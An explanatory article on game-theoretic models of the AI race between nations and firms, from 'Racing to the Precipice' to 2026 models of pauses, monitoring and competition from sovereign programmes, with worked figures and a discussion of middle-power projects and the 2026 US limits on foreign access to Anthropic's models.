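# How national AI competition affects racing and safety

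## The "Racing to the Precipice" model

National AI competition is the rivalry among states to build advanced artificial intelligence, or at least to control the AI their economies and armed forces depend on. The United States and China lead by a wide margin. Nearly every top-ranked model comes from an American or Chinese company, and about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in the two countries, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index maintained by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

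Other governments have responded with sovereign AI programmes, which are state-backed efforts to build or control AI models, computing power or both within a country or bloc. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an index of these projects grew from one in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by the middle of 2026. The count also includes national data sets, and 40% of the countries back only one project. South Korea's government, which wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers, funds a consortium led by SK Telecom that has trained a model with 519 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Abu Dhabi has a $3.5 billion government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia AI chips. Britain has put £500 million into a venture fund for domestic startups, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*.

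The motives include security, jobs, and the survival of a national language in software. Governments also worry about dependence, and recently had reason to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading American developer, to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

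Nearly all of these programmes work below the frontier, the level of the most capable existing AI models. If several did compete there, each government would have to choose between testing its systems carefully and finishing sooner. Competitors might then cut safety or speed up because they fear losing to each other, a process usually called racing dynamics.

Politicians in Washington already argue this way about China. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development over safety fears, he answered "Whoever wins AI wins" (The News International, 2026, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*). The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). In Hong Kong that December, Gao Wen, a member of China's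 national advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Two rivals are evidently enough to start such an argument, but it is less clear whether adding more makes matters worse.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the usual starting point for studying how national competition affects AI racing and safety. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford released it as a technical report in 2013, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Economists still cite it for the point that the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

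### The set-up

The model has n teams, all trying to build the first powerful AI. A team can be a company or a country, and the mathematics is the same for both. Each team has a capability c, which represents how fast it could build the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is an independent random number between 0 and an upper limit µ (the capability range), with every value equally likely.

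Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner switches on its AI. There is a disaster with probability 1 − s, and otherwise all goes well.

For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that chooses a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.1, the difference between the two. A weaker rival with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70%, whereas it would have been 20% if the first team had won.

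How often this can happen depends on µ, since a high µ makes skill matter more than risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team possible can beat the most capable team possible at full safety by dropping all its precautions, because its score of 0 is higher than the other team's 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, while capability can add up to five.

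A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's success. A two-country model from May 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), still gives 1 to a safe winner and 1 minus a penalty to a safe loser.

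To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually. One team reduces its precautions slightly, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until no team gains from further reductions, though the teams may not like the result.

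### How much safety the teams choose

The answer depends on what the teams know. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources well enough but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed.

With no information, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change.

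- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth es, because the team gets s on average if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival does. The gain is therefore εes/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, it now wins with a riskier AI. That costs ε, but only in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won. The cost is therefore ε/n.

If the gain is larger, the team keeps cutting. If the cost is larger, the team adds precautions. The two balance when es/µ = 1/n, which gives

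s = µ/(en)

with a ceiling of 1, since no team can be more than completely safe. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

In the no-information race, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, ε/µ, whether it has one rival or ten. But a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, and in a crowded field it seldom expects to win. This is why adding teams makes the race more dangerous, even if no team is irrational or indifferent to disaster.

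Next, let each team know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. Armstrong and colleagues call this private information. A team of capability x now wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing gain against cost as before leads to the condition es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

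again with a ceiling of 1. The divisor is easier to read as 1 + e(n − 1), or one plus enmity times the number of rivals. Strong teams can afford caution, because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams gamble, because without a gamble they have almost no chance, and the price of a gamble falls due only if it comes off. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5 the divisor is 1.5, so a team with a capability of 1.5 or more takes full precautions, and a team at 0.75 takes half.

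Finally, let everyone know everything, which is public information. Only the two strongest teams matter now, and what counts is the capability gap ∆ between them. Say the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must go below s − ∆, and it would then win with an AI about that safe. If it holds back, it collects (1 − e)s from the leader's success. Overtaking pays only if s − ∆ is greater than (1 − e)s, in other words if es is greater than ∆. The leader can therefore hold its safety at

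s = ∆/e

In "Racing to the Precipice", the leading team can set its safety level at its capability gap over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between the teams (or at 1, if the gap is at least as large as e), and still win. If it sets safety any higher, the runner-up has a reason to risk disaster to try to win. When e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.1 takes one tenth of full precautions and runs a 90% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the level of safety that the same lead allows.

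### What happens when teams join

These rules determine the average chance of disaster over all possible draws of capability. The table gives this average for three settings, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Setting | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
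| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

With maximal enmity, a capability range of 1 and no information, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. More than half of that increase comes from the third team, which adds about 17 percentage points. The fourth adds 8 and the fifth adds 5.

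Cutting precautions leaves both teams worse off. If both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. At the equilibrium, each still has an even chance of winning, but half of the victories end in disaster, so the expected payoff is 0.25. Neither team gains by returning to full safety alone, because the other would then usually win.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in the no-information formula only as the product en, so halving the enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues propose reducing both by building trust between nations, sharing technology and encouraging groups to merge into joint projects. The technology largely determines µ, and they see little anyone can do about it except steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

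So far the model supports the common intuition that more teams make a race more dangerous, but it does so less consistently when skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 5, the risk under no information is zero for up to ten teams and rises above zero only when an eleventh joins. Under public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 9.7% to 21.9%. The leader cuts corners when the runner-up is less than 0.5 behind, which happens in 19% of two-team races but 41% of five-team races because teams are closer together when more of them share the same capability range.

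Under private information, the same increase from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to about 1.3%. This is the only result in the paper that runs against the worry about extra competitors. Adding rivals makes each weak team more reckless. With two teams, any team with a capability below 1.5 takes less than full precautions; with five, any team below 3 does. But the strongest team wins under this rule, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. The chance that both of two teams fall below 1.5 on a scale of 5 is 9%, while the chance that all five teams fall below 3 is 7.8%. The best of five weak teams also tends to be close to the threshold, where it takes most precautions, so its average risk is one in six, compared with one in three for the best of two. Multiplying the chance that every team is weak by the winner's average risk gives 1.3% for five teams and 3.0% for two.

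This result is a weak basis for arguing for more national programmes. The reversal occurs only when skill matters much more than risk-taking, and nobody has measured µ for AI. At µ = 1 and full enmity, extra teams raise the risk under private information, as they do everywhere else. The reversal also requires each team to know its own capability but not the others'. Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the teams somehow did not remember each other's capabilities.

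### When knowing more is worse

"Racing to the Precipice" finds, to its authors' surprise, that teams in its model are never safer with information about capabilities than with none. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33.3% when each knows only its own, and 41.7% when each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its lead is small has a reason to cut corners, but teams without this information have neither reason.

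At e = 1, public information is never safer than private information, but at lower enmity and a low µ it can be. In the table, two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 face a 77.8% risk under private information and 66.7% under public. Under private information the divisor 1 + e(n − 1) cannot drop below 1, so a team with a capability of 0.3 never goes above a safety level of 0.3, however low the enmity. Under public information, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety once enmity falls to 0.3. As µ grows, private information becomes safer again, because danger then requires all n teams to be weak, and the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, danger requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, so the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µ.

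Taken literally, this is an argument for secrecy between rivals whenever enmity or the capability range is high, and Armstrong and colleagues mention encouraging teams to keep what they know secret. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race* adds that teams might adopt a culture of secrecy if the finding itself became widely known. The result also depends on the highest score always winning. When a lower score can sometimes win by luck, public information is safer than private information except where small leads are nearly decisive, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

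The no-information race described in 2013 mostly no longer exists. Anyone can look up how the released models of different countries rank, and CNAS based its claim about American and Chinese dominance on a public leaderboard. A rival's laboratory work is harder to see. Governments in 2026 are therefore probably somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases. Unfortunately, the model's predictions about the effect of more teams differ between those two cases.

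### What the model takes for granted about nations

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and list several ways to refine it. Some of the simplifications matter much more than others for a race among countries.

"Racing to the Precipice" assumes a single race with one winner. The first AI is so powerful that a losing team benefits only to the extent that it benefits from the winner's success. Each team also chooses its safety level only once. Countries that release a series of AI systems, however, can fall behind in one generation and recover in the next, and they can add precautions after seeing a rival's accident. If AI development works this way, the pressure to risk everything to win one race is weaker than in the model, though it may return whenever a government believes that the decisive system is near.

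The model assumes that enmity is the same between every pair of teams, which is hard to accept when the teams are states. Britain would presumably mind an American success much less than a Chinese one, and the United States would mind a British success even less. In the formula s = µ/(en), however, a friendly newcomer counts for exactly as much as a hostile one. If enmity varied between pairs, the danger would depend on who joined the race as well as how many, and an ally's programme might add rather little to it.

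The model draws every newcomer's capability from the same range as everyone else's, so a fifth country has a one-in-five chance of being the most capable. Much of the rise from 50% to 80% depends on this assumption. Actual capability is distributed very differently, since two countries hold about 90% of the relevant computing power. Under the public-information rule, a country that joins below the top two leaves ∆ unchanged and so adds no risk. This result is directly relevant to programmes far behind the leader.

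The last assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster, errs in the opposite direction. Armstrong and colleagues defend it almost as a matter of definition, arguing that if another team's careless AI causes the catastrophe first, that team has won the race. This works for a single all-or-nothing event, but much less well for a country that finishes fourth, continues with thin precautions because it is trying to catch up, and later releases a system that is well behind the best but still dangerous. In the model such a country is harmless, so on this point the formulas may understate how much an additional national programme adds to the risk.

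## Later race models and experiments

Later models change the assumptions of "Racing to the Precipice" and show which of its results still hold. Most of these models describe firms, but their results carry over to states if coming first brings a large reward, a disaster would harm everyone, and each state decides for itself how much risk to run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), competing firms trade off speed against safety, and countries may too, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable precautions. States differ from firms in that no authority can impose the same rule on all of them, as a government can on the companies in its territory.

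### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. This supports the 2013 finding about extra teams with a different model.

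There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit if someone reaches AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Subsidies that give each firm more resources always bring AGI closer. Below the critical number, they can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the resources on precautions, but above it they make AGI more dangerous.

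Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new public competitor can sometimes help if it is cautious. A government project that put safety ahead of speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. This result doesn't justify public entry in general, since a government that enters to catch up has different priorities.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is the hardest to apply to countries. National programmes compete for the same chips and researchers, but they also bring in public money that might not otherwise have gone into AI. The economist Li Gan assumes the opposite in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where each company keeps its own computing power however many others join.

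Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving slowly gives safety research time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

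A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. If one rule bound every lab, the reduction would only have to cover the cost of waiting, r, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is Nr because each lab counts only its own share of the losses it might cause. The second grows with N because there are more rivals from whom to take the prize. For three labs the total is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

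| Labs in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, so the row for three racing labs is also an input. The model adds the comparison with the other rows, which depends on the inputs too. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

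Gan's main calculation also holds the total danger constant when labs join at a given level of research, so extra labs matter only through their effect on behaviour. In an alternative version, each new lab brings its own danger, which seems closer to the case of a country building its own advanced systems. The pressure to race in that version peaks at three labs. A fourth or fifth lab reduces each lab's chance of winning the prize but not the value of the rest of its business, which a catastrophe would destroy. Each lab may therefore slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because something can go wrong in more places. A new national programme could thus add to the danger even if every existing programme became more careful.

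In this model, a lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down in response.

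Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed. If the accord raised the share of computing power that each lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking it from serving customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. By this reasoning, an agreement between governments that covered only testing would leave much of the race in place.

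### Luck and information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep their trade-off between capability and safety but let luck play a part. Their competitors are two states developing a powerful military technology, so there is no need to carry the results over from firms. If one state's score is d higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

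1/(1 + e^(−md))

where m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race (e here is the mathematical constant, not enmity). At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, little better than a coin toss. At m = 6 it wins 65% of the time, and at m = 50 more than 99%. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the one from 2013.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions is more likely to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race to build the first atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned how to make one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, secrecy had increased, and the British and American governments had a much better idea of what extra effort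 would achieve. The United States went on to test the bomb even though Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

Decisiveness, m, also explains why the 2013 warning about public information holds only in some races. Under public information, the danger still comes from close races. In a tie, reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by about mε/4, so halving m halves that gain, and both states quickly add precautions. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states. As m falls, they add precautions more slowly, and luck lets them beat stronger and safer rivals more often.

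In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy is safer when m is above 6, but states are better off knowing their positions in the race when it is below 6. Nobody has measured m, so it is hard to say whether AI is above or below 6, and m may rise as developers become surer of what works.

The historical cases in the paper illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This shows that a state can race against a rival it wrongly believes is ahead, but it is better evidence of haste than of reduced safety.

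Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their extension, overall safety depends partly on the loser's precautions, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems during the race. Each state then chooses less safety, because its own precautions provide only part of the protection. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its highest and both states' precautions count equally, the safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted. Contrary to the original model, a country that will probably lose can therefore make the race more dangerous.

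### Agreeing to stop

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine what such a pause would require. They model two firms, but note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China.

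Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading technology advances, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends. Eventually the added danger of further progress outweighs the added profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. The same argument works for more than two firms, so extra competitors don't by themselves make a stop impossible.

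Delays in seeing a rival stop make it harder to end a race. A firm that stops first loses ground until the other notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, though, the average delay has to be 15 times the expected time to disaster before endless racing becomes an equilibrium. Even slow monitoring can rule out endless racing if each firm is certain that the other is rational.

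Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop. Rational firms could still end the race if one stopped first and hoped the other followed, or if both stopped on an agreed date. Faster monitoring makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by breaking an agreement to stop together. A firm can continue past the agreed date until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If confirmation comes quickly, the firm loses little by waiting, and if the rival never stops, the firm avoids falling behind. When both firms reason this way, neither stops because each is waiting for the other.

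Better monitoring can therefore first hurt and then help. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 2.3 times the expected time to disaster, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 times the expected time to disaster, they cannot, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.56 times, stopping becomes possible again because stopping first is worth the risk. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that if the parties trusted each other very little, a treaty could be harder to keep with moderately fast inspections than with slow ones.

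*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and resume whenever they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms can avoid all risk by going no faster than safety research. They race anyway if the danger of going faster is low, can keep to the safe pace if it is high, and may do either if it is in between.

Faster detection helps in this version, because the firms know each other to be rational and can punish cheating by racing again. Detection slows when a company keeps its best models internal before release. For instance, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that cheats for six months before its rival can see the result gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of danger, firms keep to the safe pace only if the delay in detection is short. Fudenberg and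 Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who monitor internal models. They again think their results might apply to the United States and China, though a government may be less willing than a company to admit foreign evaluators.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and colleagues, explicitly models two states. Each chooses whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Unlike the 2013 model, it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than a rival's victory.

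In a simple case with their inputs, two equally capable states value a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 0, and a state that races against a paused rival is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.85 from its 85% chance of a safe victory, minus 15% of the harm it assigns to a catastrophe. Keeping the pause is better if that harm is more than about 2.3. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the harm needs to be only more than about 1.3, so a government that fears losing less needs less fear of catastrophe to stay in an agreement.

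This doesn't start the pause, because if the rival is already racing and sure to win, a state that pauses faces the same 15% risk and gives up its own chance of victory. Both states may therefore prefer a joint pause and still race because neither trusts the other. In Roussel and colleagues' full model, both states also pause without assurance under some conditions, while under others the leader pauses but the weaker state races to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly equal and catastrophe does not seem very damaging.

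Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls that show rising concern. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Their evidence is also mostly about scientists and the public, whereas their model depends on what governments believe. By contrast, a model of international AGI competition from RAND, a US research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

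### How people behave in a race

All these models derive behaviour from assumptions about what competitors want. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead reports an experiment on the choices players make in a short, simplified race against an opponent. Falling behind was associated with less safe choices, which fits the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues that weak teams will gamble. Players' choices also depended on the opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round.

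This support is tentative because the findings came from exploratory analyses that were not registered in advance, and such analyses are more likely to pick up chance patterns. The game also differed from the models in that an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. In the models, a disaster harms everyone, which is much of the reason competitors take too little care.

Individuals in a brief game also differ greatly from governments, which have advisers, laws and years to change course. The three versions of the game differed only in the maximum private risk, while the rival and the incentive to get ahead stayed the same. The experiment therefore offers some evidence about how players respond to being behind, but none about whether adding competitors makes them more reckless.

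## Whether sovereign AI programmes worsen the race

The case against sovereign AI programmes has three premises:

- A sovereign programme adds a competitor to the race.
- A competitor close behind the leader makes the leader take fewer precautions.
- The more countries can build advanced AI, the harder it is to agree on limits.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that AI safety advocates have mostly hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another party to the race. He calls this a bad reason to hesitate and thinks cost is a better one. The claim about the leader's precautions comes from Armstrong and colleagues. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that safety rules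 are hard to impose between countries. They write mainly about the United States and China, so applying their argument to a programme in Paris or Riyadh requires a further inference.

### How far behind the programmes are

Most sovereign programmes are too weak to compete at the frontier. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that no middle power (a country other than the United States and China with substantial wealth or technical capacity) can feasibly match American and Chinese scale and spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about capabilities.

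The European Union has one of the more ambitious plans. In July 2026 it invited bids to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). It offered €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of the total was firm at that point, and the chips would still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

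Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a new project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. He says his figures could be far off but expects them to be the right order of magnitude. At their minimum size, all seven gigafactories together would have 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what he estimates. Their €30 billion, if it all arrives, is about 7% of the $500 billion.

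McNeil reports that Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known AI developer, runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU but hasn't kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals. Leicht says that neither Mistral nor Cohere, a Canadian developer that bought Germany's Aleph Alpha, has come anywhere near the frontier.

Programmes in Asia and the Gulf are also far behind. India's sovereign AI strategy has a budget of $1.25 billion, according to Chatham House. Anthropic pays the same amount every month to rent a single computing cluster from its competitor xAI, according to Leicht. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the world's largest data centres, Stargate UAE, but depends on Nvidia and OpenAI to do it. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN is more a customer of the leaders than a competitor. It built its Arabic models on Llama 2, which the American company Meta released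 in 2023, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*.

Many governments aren't trying to win a race. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the race metaphor treats competition between companies for market share as competition between countries. Vietnam, for example, combines a domestic technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships. A programme like this may waste money, but it gives OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to shorten safety testing.

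### What a newcomer does to the leader

The 2013 model supports this distinction between near and distant competitors. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The leader's safety level is then 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

A newcomer with a capability of 0.2 changes nothing, because the runner-up is still at 0.6. A newcomer at 0.8 reduces the lead to 0.1, which cuts the leader's safety level to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%. A sovereign programme can therefore make the race more dangerous just by coming a close second.

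The effect of a new programme also depends on whose it is, because rivals differ in their enmity towards the leader. Suppose the newcomer at 0.8 belongs to an ally whose enmity is only 0.25. The ally would gamble on overtaking only if the leader's safety level rose above 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. The leader is already holding its safety at 0.3 because of the hostile team at 0.6, so the ally's arrival does not change that level. The ally would lower the leader's safety only if its enmity exceeded one third.

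Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion about allies in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology, and in each period each state decides whether to deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is behind waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or too weak to have much chance of winning. It risks deploying early if it is both very hostile and fairly capable, because cutting corners is then its best hope of winning. Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely, for instance, that Britain would trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapons project, whereas Russia might.

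Their result about close races differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, in which a tie is the worst case. In the later model, if a hostile and capable laggard catches up, the shared risk falls, because the laggard can now get the same performance from a technology it understands better. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose once, while states in the later model can wait and learn. If the later model is closer to the truth, the most dangerous position is some way behind the leader, where a state is strong enough to gamble but too weak to expect to win safely. Most sovereign programmes are nowhere near that position, and most of the countries running them are on fairly good terms with the United States.

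Stafford and colleagues suspect, but do not show, that extra competitors would add to the risk if rivals could no longer keep secrets from each other. Two evenly matched states may both hold back because each can hope to win later with a safe technology, and that hope shrinks as others join the race.

### Harm from behind the frontier

A sovereign AI programme can cause harm even if it doesn't change the leader's behaviour. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of concerns about cybersecurity. Another country's model might reach the same level a year later, when that level is no longer the frontier. It could still help an attacker break into any system whose owners had not improved their defences by then, particularly if its developer had neglected safeguards in order to catch up.

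Open release makes this harder to control, because anyone can modify an open model and share it without oversight. *Against Comparative Advantage*, which makes the case for sovereign models, acknowledges this risk and notes that Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because it had triggered the company's internal safety thresholds. Yet it also proposes that national laboratories advance the best open models. Germany's planned programme is explicitly open source.

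How much harm an open national model adds depends on which models are already available. Attackers gain almost nothing from a model weaker than the open ones that Chinese and American companies have released, but they gain something new from a stronger one, which is the outcome hoped for in the essay. The programmes that would be most useful to their own countries therefore also need the most careful safeguards.

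A weak programme might also make the leaders more afraid of losing, as the small Soviet missile force did in Washington in the late 1950s. But politicians in Washington who argue against slowing down talk about China, and there is little sign that anyone there worries about Mistral. Leicht's plan for a middle-power project relies on this lack of concern. He expects the Americans to tolerate the project at first because they won't take it seriously.

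### The case for reaching the frontier

The reassuring evidence so far is about programmes that fail to reach the frontier, but some people now want middle powers to reach it. Their case became much stronger when the US cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the government's order ended that access, along with foreign access to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting its newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies, but it had already shown how quickly access could disappear.

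Leicht finds the motive more worrying than the order. He says the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If so, loyalty offers allies little protection against the next order. A government that believes frontier AI will determine economic and military power, and that access to American models is this unreliable, has a strong reason to want its own frontier model.

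He also argues that a cheaper programme that stays a few months behind the frontier would not solve the problem. Such programmes follow the leaders by using their models, observing what they can do and sometimes training on their outputs. If the United States cut off access to its best models, these programmes would have much less to copy. The leaders would also have better AI agents to speed up their research, so the gap would grow. If the United States kept access open, middle powers could buy what they needed instead.

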